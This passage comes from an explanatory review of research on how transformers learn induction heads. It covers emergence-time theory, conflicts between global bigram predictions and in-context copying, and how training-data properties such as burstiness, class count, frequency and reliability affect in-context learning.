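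For the emergence times, they kept only these three numbers and let them follow the gradient continuously, which is the limit of very small training steps. They then proved that the numbers always emerge in the order seen in the experiments, and that the times they take to pass ½ grow as

$$T_{\text{output}}=\Theta(n),\qquad T_{\text{second layer}}=\Theta(n^2),\qquad T_{\text{first layer}}=\Theta(n^2)$$

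where Θ(·) means "in proportion to" for large n. Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the time to learn the output part and quadruples the time to form the complete induction head.

The reasons resemble those in the three-step theorem. Untrained attention returns an average in which the right label has a weight of order 1/n, so the gradient on the output number is also of order 1/n. The gradient on the second-layer number is of order 1/n² because it contains the same factor and another from the first layer's untrained average, in which the item that belongs to a label also has a weight of order 1/n. Once the output and second-layer numbers are large, the first layer has a strong gradient and learns quickly. Bietti and colleagues' estimates follow the same pattern in the sequence length T, with a factor of 1/T in the signal for $W_O^2$ and, for a given strength of $W_O^2$, a factor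 of 1/T² in the signal for $W_K^2$.

This agreement between two different models makes the scaling more credible, but the theorem on emergence times has restrictive assumptions. All items, labels and position vectors must be exactly orthogonal, so the vectors must have at least 2n dimensions. The repeated item always comes from the last pair, so the first layer always averages over nearly the whole sequence, which is where the trace of the matching item is weakest. The model still can't find the label by its location, because the position vectors are new in every sequence. The proof also assumes that positions can't attend to themselves and that the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy. In simulations, Muşat and colleagues found that the time to form an induction head approached the predicted quadratic curve.

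If the result carries over to richer data, long contexts should delay induction heads considerably. Muşat and colleagues suggest that the clustering of repeated words in natural text may counteract this by shortening the distance over which the model has to match, but they leave the idea to future work.

Two other analyses from 2024 use richer data and a more artificial training procedure. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee proved that a two-layer transformer can learn which earlier positions each token depends on. An induction head is the special case in which each token depends on the one before it. Their model, like that of Muşat and colleagues, merges the query and key matrices and starts from zero, but they train it in stages. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen, Wang and Yang studied sequences in which the next token depends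 on several previous ones. They proved that gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss leads to a generalised induction head, which matches patterns longer than a single token. According to Muşat and colleagues, this analysis also trains the layers in stages. Training in stages can show that gradient descent is able to find the mechanism, but the experimenter's schedule partly determines the order in which the parts appear.

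More recent theory often assumes part of the mechanism. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) treats the head that copies the preceding token as already understood and analyses only the second layer, where two heads learn to move forward through a graph and to backtrack, and compete during training. It relies on a highly symmetric training example, in which the path visits each neighbour of one node in turn and returns to that node after every visit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) proposes a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge.

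With more than two layers, training may not follow a single course that theory can derive. In a three-layer transformer, the pair of heads can form in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a three-layer transformer learned in-context bigrams in 12 runs with different random seeds. Three possible induction circuits competed in these runs, and the winning circuit could be identified by which parts grew together.

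## What happens when the two predictions conflict

Once a transformer has learned both the global bigrams and an induction head, they sometimes predict different tokens. In the trigger task, the model can avoid this conflict when the triggers are fixed, but not when a character can be a trigger in one sequence and an ordinary character in another.

### Rule or coincidence

Suppose the current character is h, and it has occurred once before, followed by e. If h is a trigger in this sequence, e will certainly follow again. If h is an ordinary character, e followed it by chance, and the bigram table still gives the best prediction. The best overall prediction depends on how likely h is to be a trigger.

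Bayes' theorem gives the odds. Let i be the current character, j the character that came after it earlier, and p the probability that i is a trigger before j is taken into account. With uniform outputs, a trigger has j as its output with a probability of 1/65. An ordinary i precedes j with the global probability $\pi_b(j\mid i)$. Therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{trigger}\mid j)}{P(\text{ordinary}\mid j)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1/65}{\pi_b(j\mid i)}$$

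The table below uses p = 0.15, which is about right for a character that makes up 3% of the text when each sequence has five random triggers. The figures are calculated from the rules of the task, not measured on a model.

| Global probability of the retrieved character | Probability that the current character is a trigger | Best prediction for the retrieved character | Amount the head should add to its logit |
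|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73% | 73% | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 22% | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 21% | 0.07 |

A successor is strong evidence of a trigger if it is rare under the global bigrams, but almost no evidence if it is common. A trigger and an ordinary global bigram are equally likely explanations when the successor's global probability is about 0.0027.

The last column assumes that the feed-forward layer has already supplied the logarithms of the global probabilities. The induction head then has to add

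$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{p}{65\,(1-p)\,\pi_b(j\mid i)^2}\right)$$

to the logit of j and nothing to the others. This amount varies by a factor of more than 100 within the table, so no constant will do. A head that always added 7.9 would give a character with a global probability of 0.2 a final probability of 99.9%, when the right figure is 21%.

Repetition also matters. Each further time that j follows i, the odds of a trigger grow by a factor of $1/\pi_b(j\mid i)$. For a successor with a global probability of 0.2, the probability of a trigger is 1% after one occurrence of the pair, 6% after two, 25% after three, 63% after four and 89% after five. A single different successor brings it down to zero, because a trigger's output never changes within a sequence. (The calculation ignores evidence from the rest of the sequence. If five other characters have already turned out to be triggers, for example,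 i cannot be one.)

Bietti and colleagues observed behaviour consistent with this. Their trained models often predicted the retrieved character when the global bigrams made it unlikely. When the retrieved character was already among the top global predictions, the models tended to favour those predictions instead. But the paper gives no frequencies, so we can't tell where the behaviour changes or whether the models respond to repetition as the odds require.

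The observation is still hard to reconcile with a head that adds the same amount every time. One possible explanation in the simplified model is that $W_F$, which also receives the induction head's output, lowers the logit of a retrieved character that is common overall, such as e or the space. Because $W_F$ is linear, it would have to treat a retrieved e the same way after h, where e is common, as after a character that e rarely follows.

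### Adding the predictions in the logits

Wang and Sato derived the logits for a model with hand-built weights, in which they could vary how strongly each matrix stores its associations. The factors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ multiply the two attention matrices, and $\tau_3$ multiplies $W_O^2$. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are large, the second head divides its attention equally among the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token q. The logit of a candidate v is then

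$$\xi_v\approx\ln\pi_b(v\mid q)+\tau_3\,\frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'}f(v')}$$

where f(v) is the number of times v has followed q in the sequence. (There is a small correction if the sequence begins with q.) The fraction is v's share of the in-context continuations.

Suppose the global favourite after q has a probability of 0.5 and the copied token has a probability of 0.01. The favourite starts with a lead of ln 50, or about 3.9. If the favourite has not itself followed q in the sequence, the copied token wins only if $\tau_3$ times its share of the continuations of q exceeds 3.9. A $\tau_3$ of 4 is enough if the copied token is the only one that has followed q, but $\tau_3$ has to exceed 7.8 if the copied token accounts for half the continuations.

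If only two tokens have followed q, the most likely next token must be one of those two or whichever remaining token has the highest global logit, because the remaining tokens have only their global logits.

The construction's formula uses shares rather than counts, so it differs from the Bayesian calculation in two ways. It adds the same amount for a pair that has occurred once as for a pair that has occurred twenty times without exception, whereas in the Bayesian calculation repetition can turn a probable coincidence into a probable rule. A single exception proves that q is not a trigger, but if the pair has occurred many times, the exception only slightly reduces the copied token's share in the formula. A trained model could depart from the construction in both respects.

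With all three factors equal to 1, the head's contribution is too small to overcome most global preferences, and it also depends on the tokens' positions. Wang and Sato compare two tokens that have each followed q once and are equally unlikely globally. The vector at the later token contains traces of both earlier occurrences of q, which tends to raise that token's logit. But the first head spreads its attention over more positions at the later token, which weakens those traces. If the earlier token is at position 100, their formula gives the later one the higher logit only when it comes within the next 37 positions. Larger values of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ remove this dependence on position.

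Wang and Sato conclude that global knowledge in their model "solely suppresses inappropriate predictions", because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the sign of a single logit has no meaning.

In the invented three-token language, for example, gradient descent starting from zero reaches values that give the same predictions as the logarithms, but the contribution to c after a is positive.

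A better test is to remove the bigram table and see how the prediction changes. Suppose the induction head adds 1 to the logit of b. The probability of c is then 0.21 without the table and 0.52 with it, so global knowledge promotes c here. The table suppresses some tokens only by raising others relative to them.

### Prompts with two conflicting pairs

Wang and Sato also tested how a trained model combines the predictions. They built sequences from the capital-country pairs in the Google Analogy Dataset, with a comma after each pair. The model's vocabulary was 232 words and the comma.

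Each capital had ten false countries, to make the global bigrams less predictable. Each false pair was between 1% and 10% as frequent as the true one, so the true country had a probability between about 50% and 91%. In every sequence, five capitals also served as random triggers, with outputs from the whole vocabulary. The model had two layers, relative positions and about two million parameters.

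The test used a capital A and two words, $B_1$ and $B_2$, that did not follow it in the global bigrams. Each prompt repeated the pair A $B_1$ several times, then A $B_2$ several times, and ended with A. The number of times each pair occurred varied across 1,000 prompts.

As the formula implies, the model predicted $B_1$ more often as its share grew, and its preference switched from one word to the other when the two counts were nearly equal. This also suggests that position had little effect, since $B_2$ always came later and a strong position effect would have favored one of the words at equal counts.

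Sometimes the model predicted a word from the global bigrams instead. This was more likely when $B_1$ and $B_2$ were equally frequent, which the formula also explains. When their counts are equal, each word receives only $\tau_3/2$. A word that the global bigrams favour by between $\tau_3/2$ and $\tau_3$ therefore wins when the counts are equal, but loses when $B_1$ or $B_2$ has nearly the whole share.

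Global predictions were also more common when one of the two words filled almost all of the prompt. Wang and Sato suggest that the global favourite's lead may be smaller than $\tau_3$ over one word but larger over the other. When the second word fills almost all of the prompt, the first would have too small a share to overtake the favourite, and the second still couldn't overtake it. But in their hand-built model, all pairs absent from the global bigrams have the same small threshold probability, so the favourite's lead over both words would be equal. The explanation can hold only if the trained model gives the two words different global logits.

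The prompts could not occur in training, because a trigger has only one output in each sequence and an ordinary capital is never followed by $B_1$ or $B_2$. The test therefore shows how the learned mechanism combines predictions in an unfamiliar situation, but not how well the model can infer from a normal sequence whether A is a trigger.

### A trigger with two valid successors

In the original trigger task, only one of the two predictors can be useful after a given token, though the model may not be able to determine which. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti changed the task so that both are useful after the same token. Their task has one fixed trigger, q, and its output is a character chosen at random for each sequence. Each time q occurs, a generic token replaces that output with probability α. The generic token is the same in all sequences,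 and α is 0.5 in the main experiment.

The generic token is thus a global bigram of q. The model can store this bigram in its weights, but it has to read the correct token, which also follows q, from the sequence. The sequence always ends with q, and the loss is computed only on the prediction after that final q.

Each ability lowers the expected loss. A uniform guess over the 65 characters and the generic token has a loss of 4.19. A global table that gives the generic token a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally has a loss of 2.78. A model that also finds the correct token and gives each successor a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible value.

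Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a two-layer transformer with vectors of length 256 and a ReLU feed-forward layer after each attention layer. Within about five training steps, it predicted the generic token with a probability close to 1. This was too high, since the best global prediction is 0.5, possibly because the early steps were large. The model then slowly formed an induction head, and the probability of the generic token settled near 0.5.

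The same thing happened when the model learned the induction head first. In another run, Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a model without generic tokens, then continued its training with them. The generic token's probability again rose close to 1 within a few steps before falling to about 0.5. A new global association can therefore temporarily override an induction head that already works.

To find where the model stored the generic token, they removed the second feed-forward layer after training and tested the rest on sequences without generic tokens. The probability of the correct token was then about 0.98, compared with roughly 0.5 in the full model. The remaining parts had learned to copy almost perfectly, but the feed-forward layer was adding a competing prediction to the logits. (Chen, Bruna and Bietti report a related effect from truncating feed-forward weights in the Pythia language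 models.)

The location depends on the architecture, as their tests of other combinations show.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | generic token very likely | correct token at about 0.98 |
| ReLU | linear | correct token more likely, lowest loss | correct token more likely |
| linear | ReLU | generic token more likely | correct token more likely |

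When only the first layer was nonlinear, removing it worked better than removing the second. The results support a division between feed-forward layers and attention, but they don't show that the generic token comes from the last layer in every model. Chen, Bruna and Bietti also varied the share of parameters in the feed-forward layers while keeping the total fixed. Models with fewer feed-forward parameters had a higher loss on the global bigrams after 100 training steps.

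The stored association was also less specific than a bigram. Probing the second feed-forward layer with each token's embedding gave the generic token a high logit after every input, not just after q. The loss covers only predictions after q, so it doesn't train the layer to distinguish q from other tokens. The layer may have learned to raise the generic token's logit regardless of input, which is even simpler than learning a row of a bigram table.

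### Why the model learns the generic token first

Chen, Bruna and Bietti explain why transformers learn the generic token early by analyzing the first gradient step of a smaller model. This model has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, which contribute separately to the logits. The vector at each position already combines the current token with the previous one, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. All embeddings are orthogonal, the trained matrices start at zero, and the ordinary bigrams are uniform.

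The feed-forward layer receives the final token's vector, which always contains q. The generic token comes next in a fraction α of the examples, so the gradient consistently strengthens the link from q to the generic token. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence. Each ordinary token makes up about 1/N of that average, where N is the number of ordinary tokens, so its link to the generic token grows about 1/N as fast.

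After one step, the generic token's logit exceeds the highest of the others by about

$$\eta_f\,\alpha\quad\text{from the feed-forward layer},\qquad \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N}\quad\text{from attention}$$

where $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the step sizes for the two layers. For α = 0.5, N = 65 and step sizes of 1, these leads are 0.5 and 0.008.

The theorem also bounds the sampling error that comes from computing the gradient on a finite number of sequences. For the feed-forward layer, the signal stands out from this error with a batch size that grows only as the logarithm of N. For attention, the guarantee requires a batch size at least proportional to N and a step size proportional to N. Chen, Bruna and Bietti therefore identify gradient noise as a key reason the feed-forward layer learns the generic token first.

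At the size of their experiment, however, noise seems to matter much less than the difference in signal. The requirement of N sequences comes from a term in the bound that allows for the largest contribution a single sequence could make, but the variances in their proof are far smaller. For N = 65, sequences of 256 tokens and a batch of 512, these variances give a standard error of about 4% of the signal for the feed-forward link from q to the generic token, and about 5% for the corresponding attention link. Both estimates are reliable, but the feed-forward signal is 65 times as large, which alone would give the feed-forward layer its head start if the step sizes were equal.

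The same analysis may explain why copying takes longer. According to the paper's appendix, early updates are of order 1 for the feed-forward matrix, 1/N for the value matrix (which here also serves as $W_O^2$), and 1/N² for the matrix that controls attention. This matches the order in which the parts of the induction head develop without a feed-forward layer.

These are estimates for the start of training in a one-layer model. They do not show that learning the generic token delays the induction head, because the gradients on attention would be small at this stage anyway. The experiments don't settle the question either, since none compares how long the head takes to form with and without a generic token.

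### How attention avoids the generic token

Half of the tokens that follow q in the sequence are generic, so an ordinary induction head would divide its attention between them and the correct token. The trained head instead attended to occurrences of the correct token after q and ignored the generic ones. In the model first trained without generic tokens, the head initially attended to every token after q and became selective during the second phase.

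To do this, the second attention matrix needs one more association than the usual induction head. It has to give a high score to positions that record "q came before" and a negative score to positions that hold the generic token. Chen, Bruna and Bietti also found that the value matrix linked ordinary tokens to their own output vectors but had no strong link for the generic token, so the head would hardly copy a generic token even if it attended to one.

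A theorem establishes a version of this selectivity for the one-layer model. Suppose the feed-forward layer has already learned the generic token, the value matrix has begun to learn its links, and the data are unlimited. One gradient step then gives positions right after q a higher attention score than all other positions, by at least order $1/N^3$. Among the positions after q, those with the correct token score higher than those with the generic token, but the guaranteed margin is smaller, of order $1/N^4$.

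The paper's appendix gives a preliminary explanation of this selectivity. Early in training, the model still gives the generic token a probability below α, so raising its logit would lower the loss. The value matrix already links every token weakly to the generic output. The link from the generic token is weaker by a factor of α, because that token occurs less often in the sequences and so had less influence on the first update. Attending to it therefore raises the generic logit less than attending to an ordinary token does, so the gradient lowers its attention score.

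Chen, Bruna and Bietti point out that this result would reverse if the generic token were more frequent than the other tokens, and they leave a more robust proof to future work. The limitation matters for real text, where generic words such as "the" are among the most frequent. A language model may still learn to ignore these words when it copies, but this argument would not explain it.

Without feed-forward layers, the attention layers have to store both kinds of association. To study how one matrix can hold both, Chen, Bruna and Bietti trained a linear associative memory that receives the correct token directly. They proved that with two ordinary tokens and α between 0.2 and 0.4, the full matrix learns to predict the generic token with the correct probability, α. The matrix can be split into independent components of different strengths, and if only the strongest is kept, the probability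 of the generic token approaches zero as training continues. The matrix therefore stores the two predictions in separate directions, with the generic token in the weaker one.

In the two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, the separation was less clean. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti kept only the strongest 5% of the components of the first layer's output matrix, the model predicted the correct token slightly better. When they kept only 1%, it performed badly, evidently because some of the weaker components were necessary for copying.

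### Heads that switch off

A copying head can also avoid a conflict by contributing nothing when the global bigrams are sufficient. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo and colleagues studied this behaviour in a task they call Bigram-Backcopy. Each sequence opens with a special marker and then follows global bigrams estimated from tiny Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The three most frequent tokens are fixed triggers, and the token after a trigger copies the one before it. For example, if *e* is a trigger, *m e* is followed by another *m*.

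Guo and colleagues describe an active-dormant mechanism. The attention head is active at the three trigger tokens, where the model needs to copy, and dormant at the other 61, where the bigram table gives the best prediction.

The softmax makes an attention head's weights sum to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. It can still have almost no effect if it puts nearly all its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Such a token is often called an attention sink. The start-of-text marker is a natural choice because it is present in every sequence and visible from every position. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined used this marker in a similar way.

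The hand-built weights for the trigger task have no attention sink, so the second head disturbs the bigram predictions at ordinary characters. With a sink, the head could leave those predictions unchanged.

Bigram-Backcopy is easier than the trigger task in two ways. The token to copy is always one place back, so the head does not have to search for an earlier match. The triggers are also fixed, so the current token alone determines whether the head should be active. With random triggers, the head can safely switch off if the current character has not occurred before. If it has, whether to copy depends on which characters followed it and how often, so the head has to retrieve that information before the model can determine whether to use it.

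## Experiments that change the training data

The content of the training sequences affects whether an induction head forms and how fast. Bietti and colleagues varied the triggers and outputs in their task and used the recall probes to see which matrices learned more slowly. Other researchers changed how often items recur, how many kinds of item there are and how common each kind is.

### Fewer, rarer or random triggers

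Three changes to the triggers slowed the learning of in-context bigrams. The outputs were uniform in all of these runs, and all four matrices trained together.

| Change | Setting | Slower to learn, according to the probes |
|---|---|---|
| fewer triggers | one fixed trigger, the most frequent character | $W_O^2$ |
| rarer triggers | five fixed triggers, the 6th to 10th most frequent characters | $W_O^2$ |
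| random instead of fixed triggers | new triggers in each sequence, common characters more often | $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ |

Bietti and colleagues attribute the slow learning of $W_O^2$ to a shortage of output tokens. Any character can be an output, so $W_O^2$ needs 65 links however few triggers there are. With one trigger, a batch of 512 sequences uses each character as an output in only about 8 of them. With five triggers, the number is about 39. Rarer triggers don't reduce the number of different outputs, but each output recurs fewer times within its sequence. ("Rare" is relative here, since all five of these characters belong to the most common sixth of the vocabulary.)

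When triggers are random, $W_O^2$ still has plenty of training data, but $W_K^2$ must store more links, one for every character that can be a trigger. Characters that are rarely triggers provide few examples for learning these links.

The probes exaggerate this last difference. With fixed triggers, the $W_K^2$ probe tests only the links for those triggers, which can be as few as one. With random triggers, it tests links for all 65 tokens in the vocabulary. Recall would take longer to reach 100% on 65 links than on one even if each link grew at the same speed. But the in-context loss, which doesn't depend on the probe, also fell more slowly with random triggers.

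We can't tell from a late rise in a probe which part caused the delay either, and Bietti and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. Image experiments by Singh and colleagues support it. In those experiments, more classes likewise delayed only the matching, and more labels, with less data for each, delayed only the copying.

### Outputs drawn from the global bigrams

In another experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained one model on outputs drawn uniformly and another on outputs drawn from the trigger's row in the global bigram table, with three random triggers in both cases. They then tested each model on both kinds of output.

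The model trained on uniform outputs copied well in both tests. The model trained on bigram outputs was less accurate on uniform test outputs, which often included characters that rarely follow the trigger in Shakespeare. The probes also showed weaker recall in its $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$. Recall in $W_K^1$ was about the same in the two models, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to a previous-token head being useful at every position, whatever the outputs are.

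They suggest that recall is weaker because uniform outputs are more diverse and because the feed-forward layer already predicts bigram outputs fairly well, so little gradient may reach the induction head.

The invented three-token language illustrates the second reason. Suppose a is a trigger and the model has learned the bigram table. If the output is c, which has probability 0.7 in the table, the gradient on its logit is only −0.3. Over outputs drawn from the same row, the average size of the gradient on the correct logit is 1 − (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7²) = 0.46. It is 0.67 when the outputs are uniform and the model predicts them uniformly.

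With 65 characters, the loss of gradient is probably smaller. If ten successors were equally likely and the others impossible, the average push would be 0.90, compared with 0.98 for uniform outputs. The lack of diversity looks more serious. If a character follows a trigger with a global probability of 0.001, it is that trigger's output in one of every 1,000 sequences, compared with one in 65 with uniform outputs. If the character is rare after most triggers, its link in $W_O^2$ gets very little training.

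Drawing trigger outputs from the bigram table also gives a statistical reason to copy less, separate from any effect on gradients. With uniform outputs, an unusual successor is evidence that the current character is a trigger. A single earlier pair provides no such evidence when triggers and ordinary characters draw their successors from the same table. In the earlier example, the current character has a 15% prior probability of being a trigger, and its earlier successor has a global probability of 0.001. Seeing that pair raises the probability of a trigger to 73% with uniform outputs but leaves it at 15% with bigram outputs, so a common successor is often a better guess than the copied one.

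A model that learned its training data perfectly would therefore still make mistakes on uniform outputs at a trigger's second occurrence. By the third, it could predict the output reliably because such a rare pair would already have repeated. This calculation can explain some of the lower accuracy but not the weaker recall in the two matrices.

### When memorising also works

In the trigger task, a model can't memorise the outputs because they change from sequence to sequence. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which memorising and copying both give the right answer during training, so they could measure which of the two each kind of data encourages.

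Each sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. Every class of character keeps the same label throughout training. The model is a 12-layer transformer with vectors of length 64, and a separate image network embeds the images.

The main variable was burstiness, the tendency of items to appear in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the class of the final image appears three times among the eight examples. A second class also appears three times, so choosing the most common label isn't enough. In the other sequences, images are drawn at random. With 1,600 classes, the final image's class appears in the context only about 0.5% of the time, so the model has to rely on its weights.

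Chan and colleagues tested the two abilities separately.

- For in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two new classes, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and then another image from one of the two. They compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so chance was 50%.
- For in-weights learning, they used familiar classes with their usual labels but left the final image's class out of the context. Chance was about 1 in 1,600.

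A larger share of bursty sequences and a larger number of classes each improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. When 90% of the sequences were bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800. With too few classes, the model memorised the labels, so burstiness alone was not enough for in-context learning.

Adding classes makes memorising harder partly because each class appears less often. Chan and colleagues found that the model with 1,600 classes memorised less than models with fewer classes even after the same number of exposures to each class. The result for 12,800 classes is harder to interpret because they created the extra classes by rotating and reflecting the original images. A symmetrical character looks the same after some of these changes but has a different label, so the model sees one image with several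 labels.

Chan and colleagues also gave each class a set of possible labels and chose one at random for each sequence, so the label was consistent within a sequence but not across sequences. Increasing the number of labels per class improved in-context learning on its own. This setup resembles the trigger task, where the output also stays the same only within one sequence.

Chan and colleagues varied how much the images within a class differed. In the easiest condition, they were all identical. In harder ones, the researchers added noise to the image or used 20 drawings by different people. This variation made classes harder to recognise but, unexpectedly, it generally improved in-context learning, because it interfered with memorising more than with comparing images in the same sequence.

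These effects of the data depend on the architecture. Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with the same number of parameters as the transformer. Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it. None did better than chance on the in-context test.

### Zipfian frequencies and coexistence

In the experiments described so far, all classes were equally common, and no model was good at both kinds of learning. Chan and colleagues then varied the class frequencies according to Zipf's law, using 12,800 classes and 90% bursty sequences. They measured in-weights learning separately for the ten most common classes and for the rest.

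| Zipf exponent | In-context learning | In-weights learning, ten most common classes | In-weights learning, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally common) | high | absent | chance |
| 1 | high | high | chance |
| well above 1 | lost | better than at 0 | chance |

In this experiment, both abilities were strong only at an exponent of 1. Word frequencies in natural languages have roughly the same exponent, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on how the model is trained.

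With an exponent of 1, memorisation and in-context lookup coexist, but the model memorised only the ten most common of 12,800 classes and looked up the rest in the context. Those ten classes make up about 29% of the data, compared with 0.08% when all classes are equally common. With an exponent of 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, so the model rarely needs to copy anything unfamiliar.

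These tests also don't show which label the model predicts when its weights and the context favor different ones. In the in-weights test, the context doesn't contain the right class, so the model has no label to copy. In the main in-context test, the classes are new, so the model hasn't learned labels for them. Chan and colleagues also tested familiar classes with new labels in their earlier experiments with equal frequencies, and accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. But this test also compared only the scores for labels 0 and 1, so a strong prediction of the old label would usually not have lowered accuracy.

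Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't look for induction heads. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, reproduced the effects of burstiness, many classes and skewed frequencies in a network with only two attention layers followed by a feed-forward classifier, so the effects don't require a 12-layer model or feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

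Reddy's task replaces the images with points that scatter around fixed centres, one for each class. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) describes a close copy, with points in eight dimensions and 32 labels that several classes can share. One parameter sets the scatter within a class, and another, B, sets how many times each class in the context appears. In the limit of infinitely many classes, every sequence uses new centres, so the model has no recurring classes to memorise.

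A high B isn't necessary for an induction head. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a model on data in which the right class always appeared exactly once in the context, and the model developed the usual pair of heads in a single phase of learning. The important condition seems to be that the context regularly contains the answer. Including three examples of the same class is one way to ensure this, and it may also make the answer easier to find.

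### Why more classes can help or hinder

Adding classes improved in-context learning for Chan and colleagues but delayed the induction head for Singh and colleagues, though both used images of handwritten characters. The results differ because Chan and colleagues kept the labels fixed, so adding classes made it harder to memorise them, which was the alternative to learning in context. Singh and colleagues drew new labels for each sequence, which made memorising impossible, so adding classes only made matching harder.

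*The emergence of sparse attention* also describes a task without a useful alternative to copying. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues studied how attention becomes sparse, meaning that a head gives nearly all its weight to a few positions. Both parts of an induction head need this kind of attention. In their associative recall task, the model reads a list of pairs and then has to complete one of them. The length of the plateau before the model solved the task closely followed

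$$T_{\text{plateau}}=0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long.

The fitted exponent of 2.25 is close to the exponent of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived for their model. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it is weak evidence about natural text because the two tasks are similar. In both, the number of repeated items stays the same while the number of distractors grows with the context. In natural text, a longer context also contains more repetition, which can reverse the effect.

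Zucchet and colleagues left repetition within the context out of this formula. Elsewhere in the paper, they varied how often whole sequences repeated in the training data and report benefits from this repetition.

### How often a token recurs, and how reliably

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied how much repetition a language model needs to form induction heads when it has to predict every token in a text, not just a label at the end. They first chose passages of web text so that a set proportion contained at least one repeated bigram. When the proportion was larger, the strongest head's prefix-matching score rose more steeply and ended higher, but the emergence point didn't shift significantly. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated bigram, no induction head emerged.

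A passage with one repeated bigram counts the same in this experiment as a passage with twenty. Aoyama and colleagues therefore defined two finer measures. For a sequence s,

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0),\qquad \text{reliability}=\frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,\,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,\,0)}$$

where |s| is the length of the sequence, c(w) the number of times token w occurs in it, and c(b) the number of times bigram b occurs. Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before. Reliability is roughly the share of those tokens whose next token is also the same as before.

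In the sequence *a b c d a b e d*, the second a, the second b and the second d are repeats, so the frequency is 3/8. Only the second a is followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 1/3. An induction head would predict the next token correctly after the second a and incorrectly after the second b.

Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences of 64 tokens from the global bigrams of web text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. The first 32 tokens contained no repeats. After that, the generator repeated an earlier token with a set probability (the frequency), and followed a repeated token with one of its earlier successors with a second probability (the reliability). They trained a separate two-layer transformer with 50 million parameters for each of the 60 combinations of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, all between 0.01 and 0.9.

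The combinations that produced induction heads were clearly separated from the others. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed when the reliability was 0.3 or more, but not at 0.1 or 0.2. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when the frequency was 0.9. To describe the boundary, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model:

$$\text{score}\approx\sigma\bigl(4.299\,(0.472\ln F+1.251\ln R+2.322)\bigr)$$

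where F is the frequency, R the reliability and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The score is 0.5 when

$$R=0.156\,F^{-0.378}$$

The required reliability is about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01 and about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1. A tenfold rise in frequency therefore lowers the required reliability by a factor of about 2.4.

The value of 0.37 is higher than the 0.3 at which heads formed in the experiment, partly because the curve marks a score of 0.5, which already indicates a strong head. At a frequency of 0.1, the fitted formula gives a score of 0.24 for a reliability of 0.3, compared with 0.03 for a reliability of 0.2. The formula puts the sharp rise in about the right place, but the boundary is not the exact point below which no head can form.

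Aoyama and colleagues conclude that reliability matters more than frequency. Swapping the two values leaves the number of repeated bigrams unchanged but can change whether an induction head forms. For example, a head formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values reversed. This makes sense for a copying mechanism, since copying is often wrong when repeats are unreliable.

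The published algorithm complicates the comparison. When the generator reuses an earlier successor, that token is a repeat, so the next step can reuse a successor too. At high reliability, one repeat often starts a long copied passage. If the code follows the algorithm as printed, about half the tokens would eventually be repeats at a frequency setting of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9. Some of the apparent effect of reliability would then be an effect of frequency.

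The boundary doesn't apply directly to natural text either. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. No model in the grid formed an induction head at a reliability as low as 0.1, yet models trained on this text with a 64-token context did.

One likely reason is that the generator applies the same reliability to every token. In real text, when a rare surname is split into two fragments, the second may follow the first almost every time, while "the" is followed by a different token nearly every time. Average reliability can therefore be low even when copying works well for many tokens. Aoyama and colleagues do not establish how much reliability varies between words.

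### Nine artificial languages

The sequences in the grid all used bigrams from real text. To find out which properties of those bigrams matter, Aoyama and colleagues replaced them with nine transition tables of their own, varying three properties.

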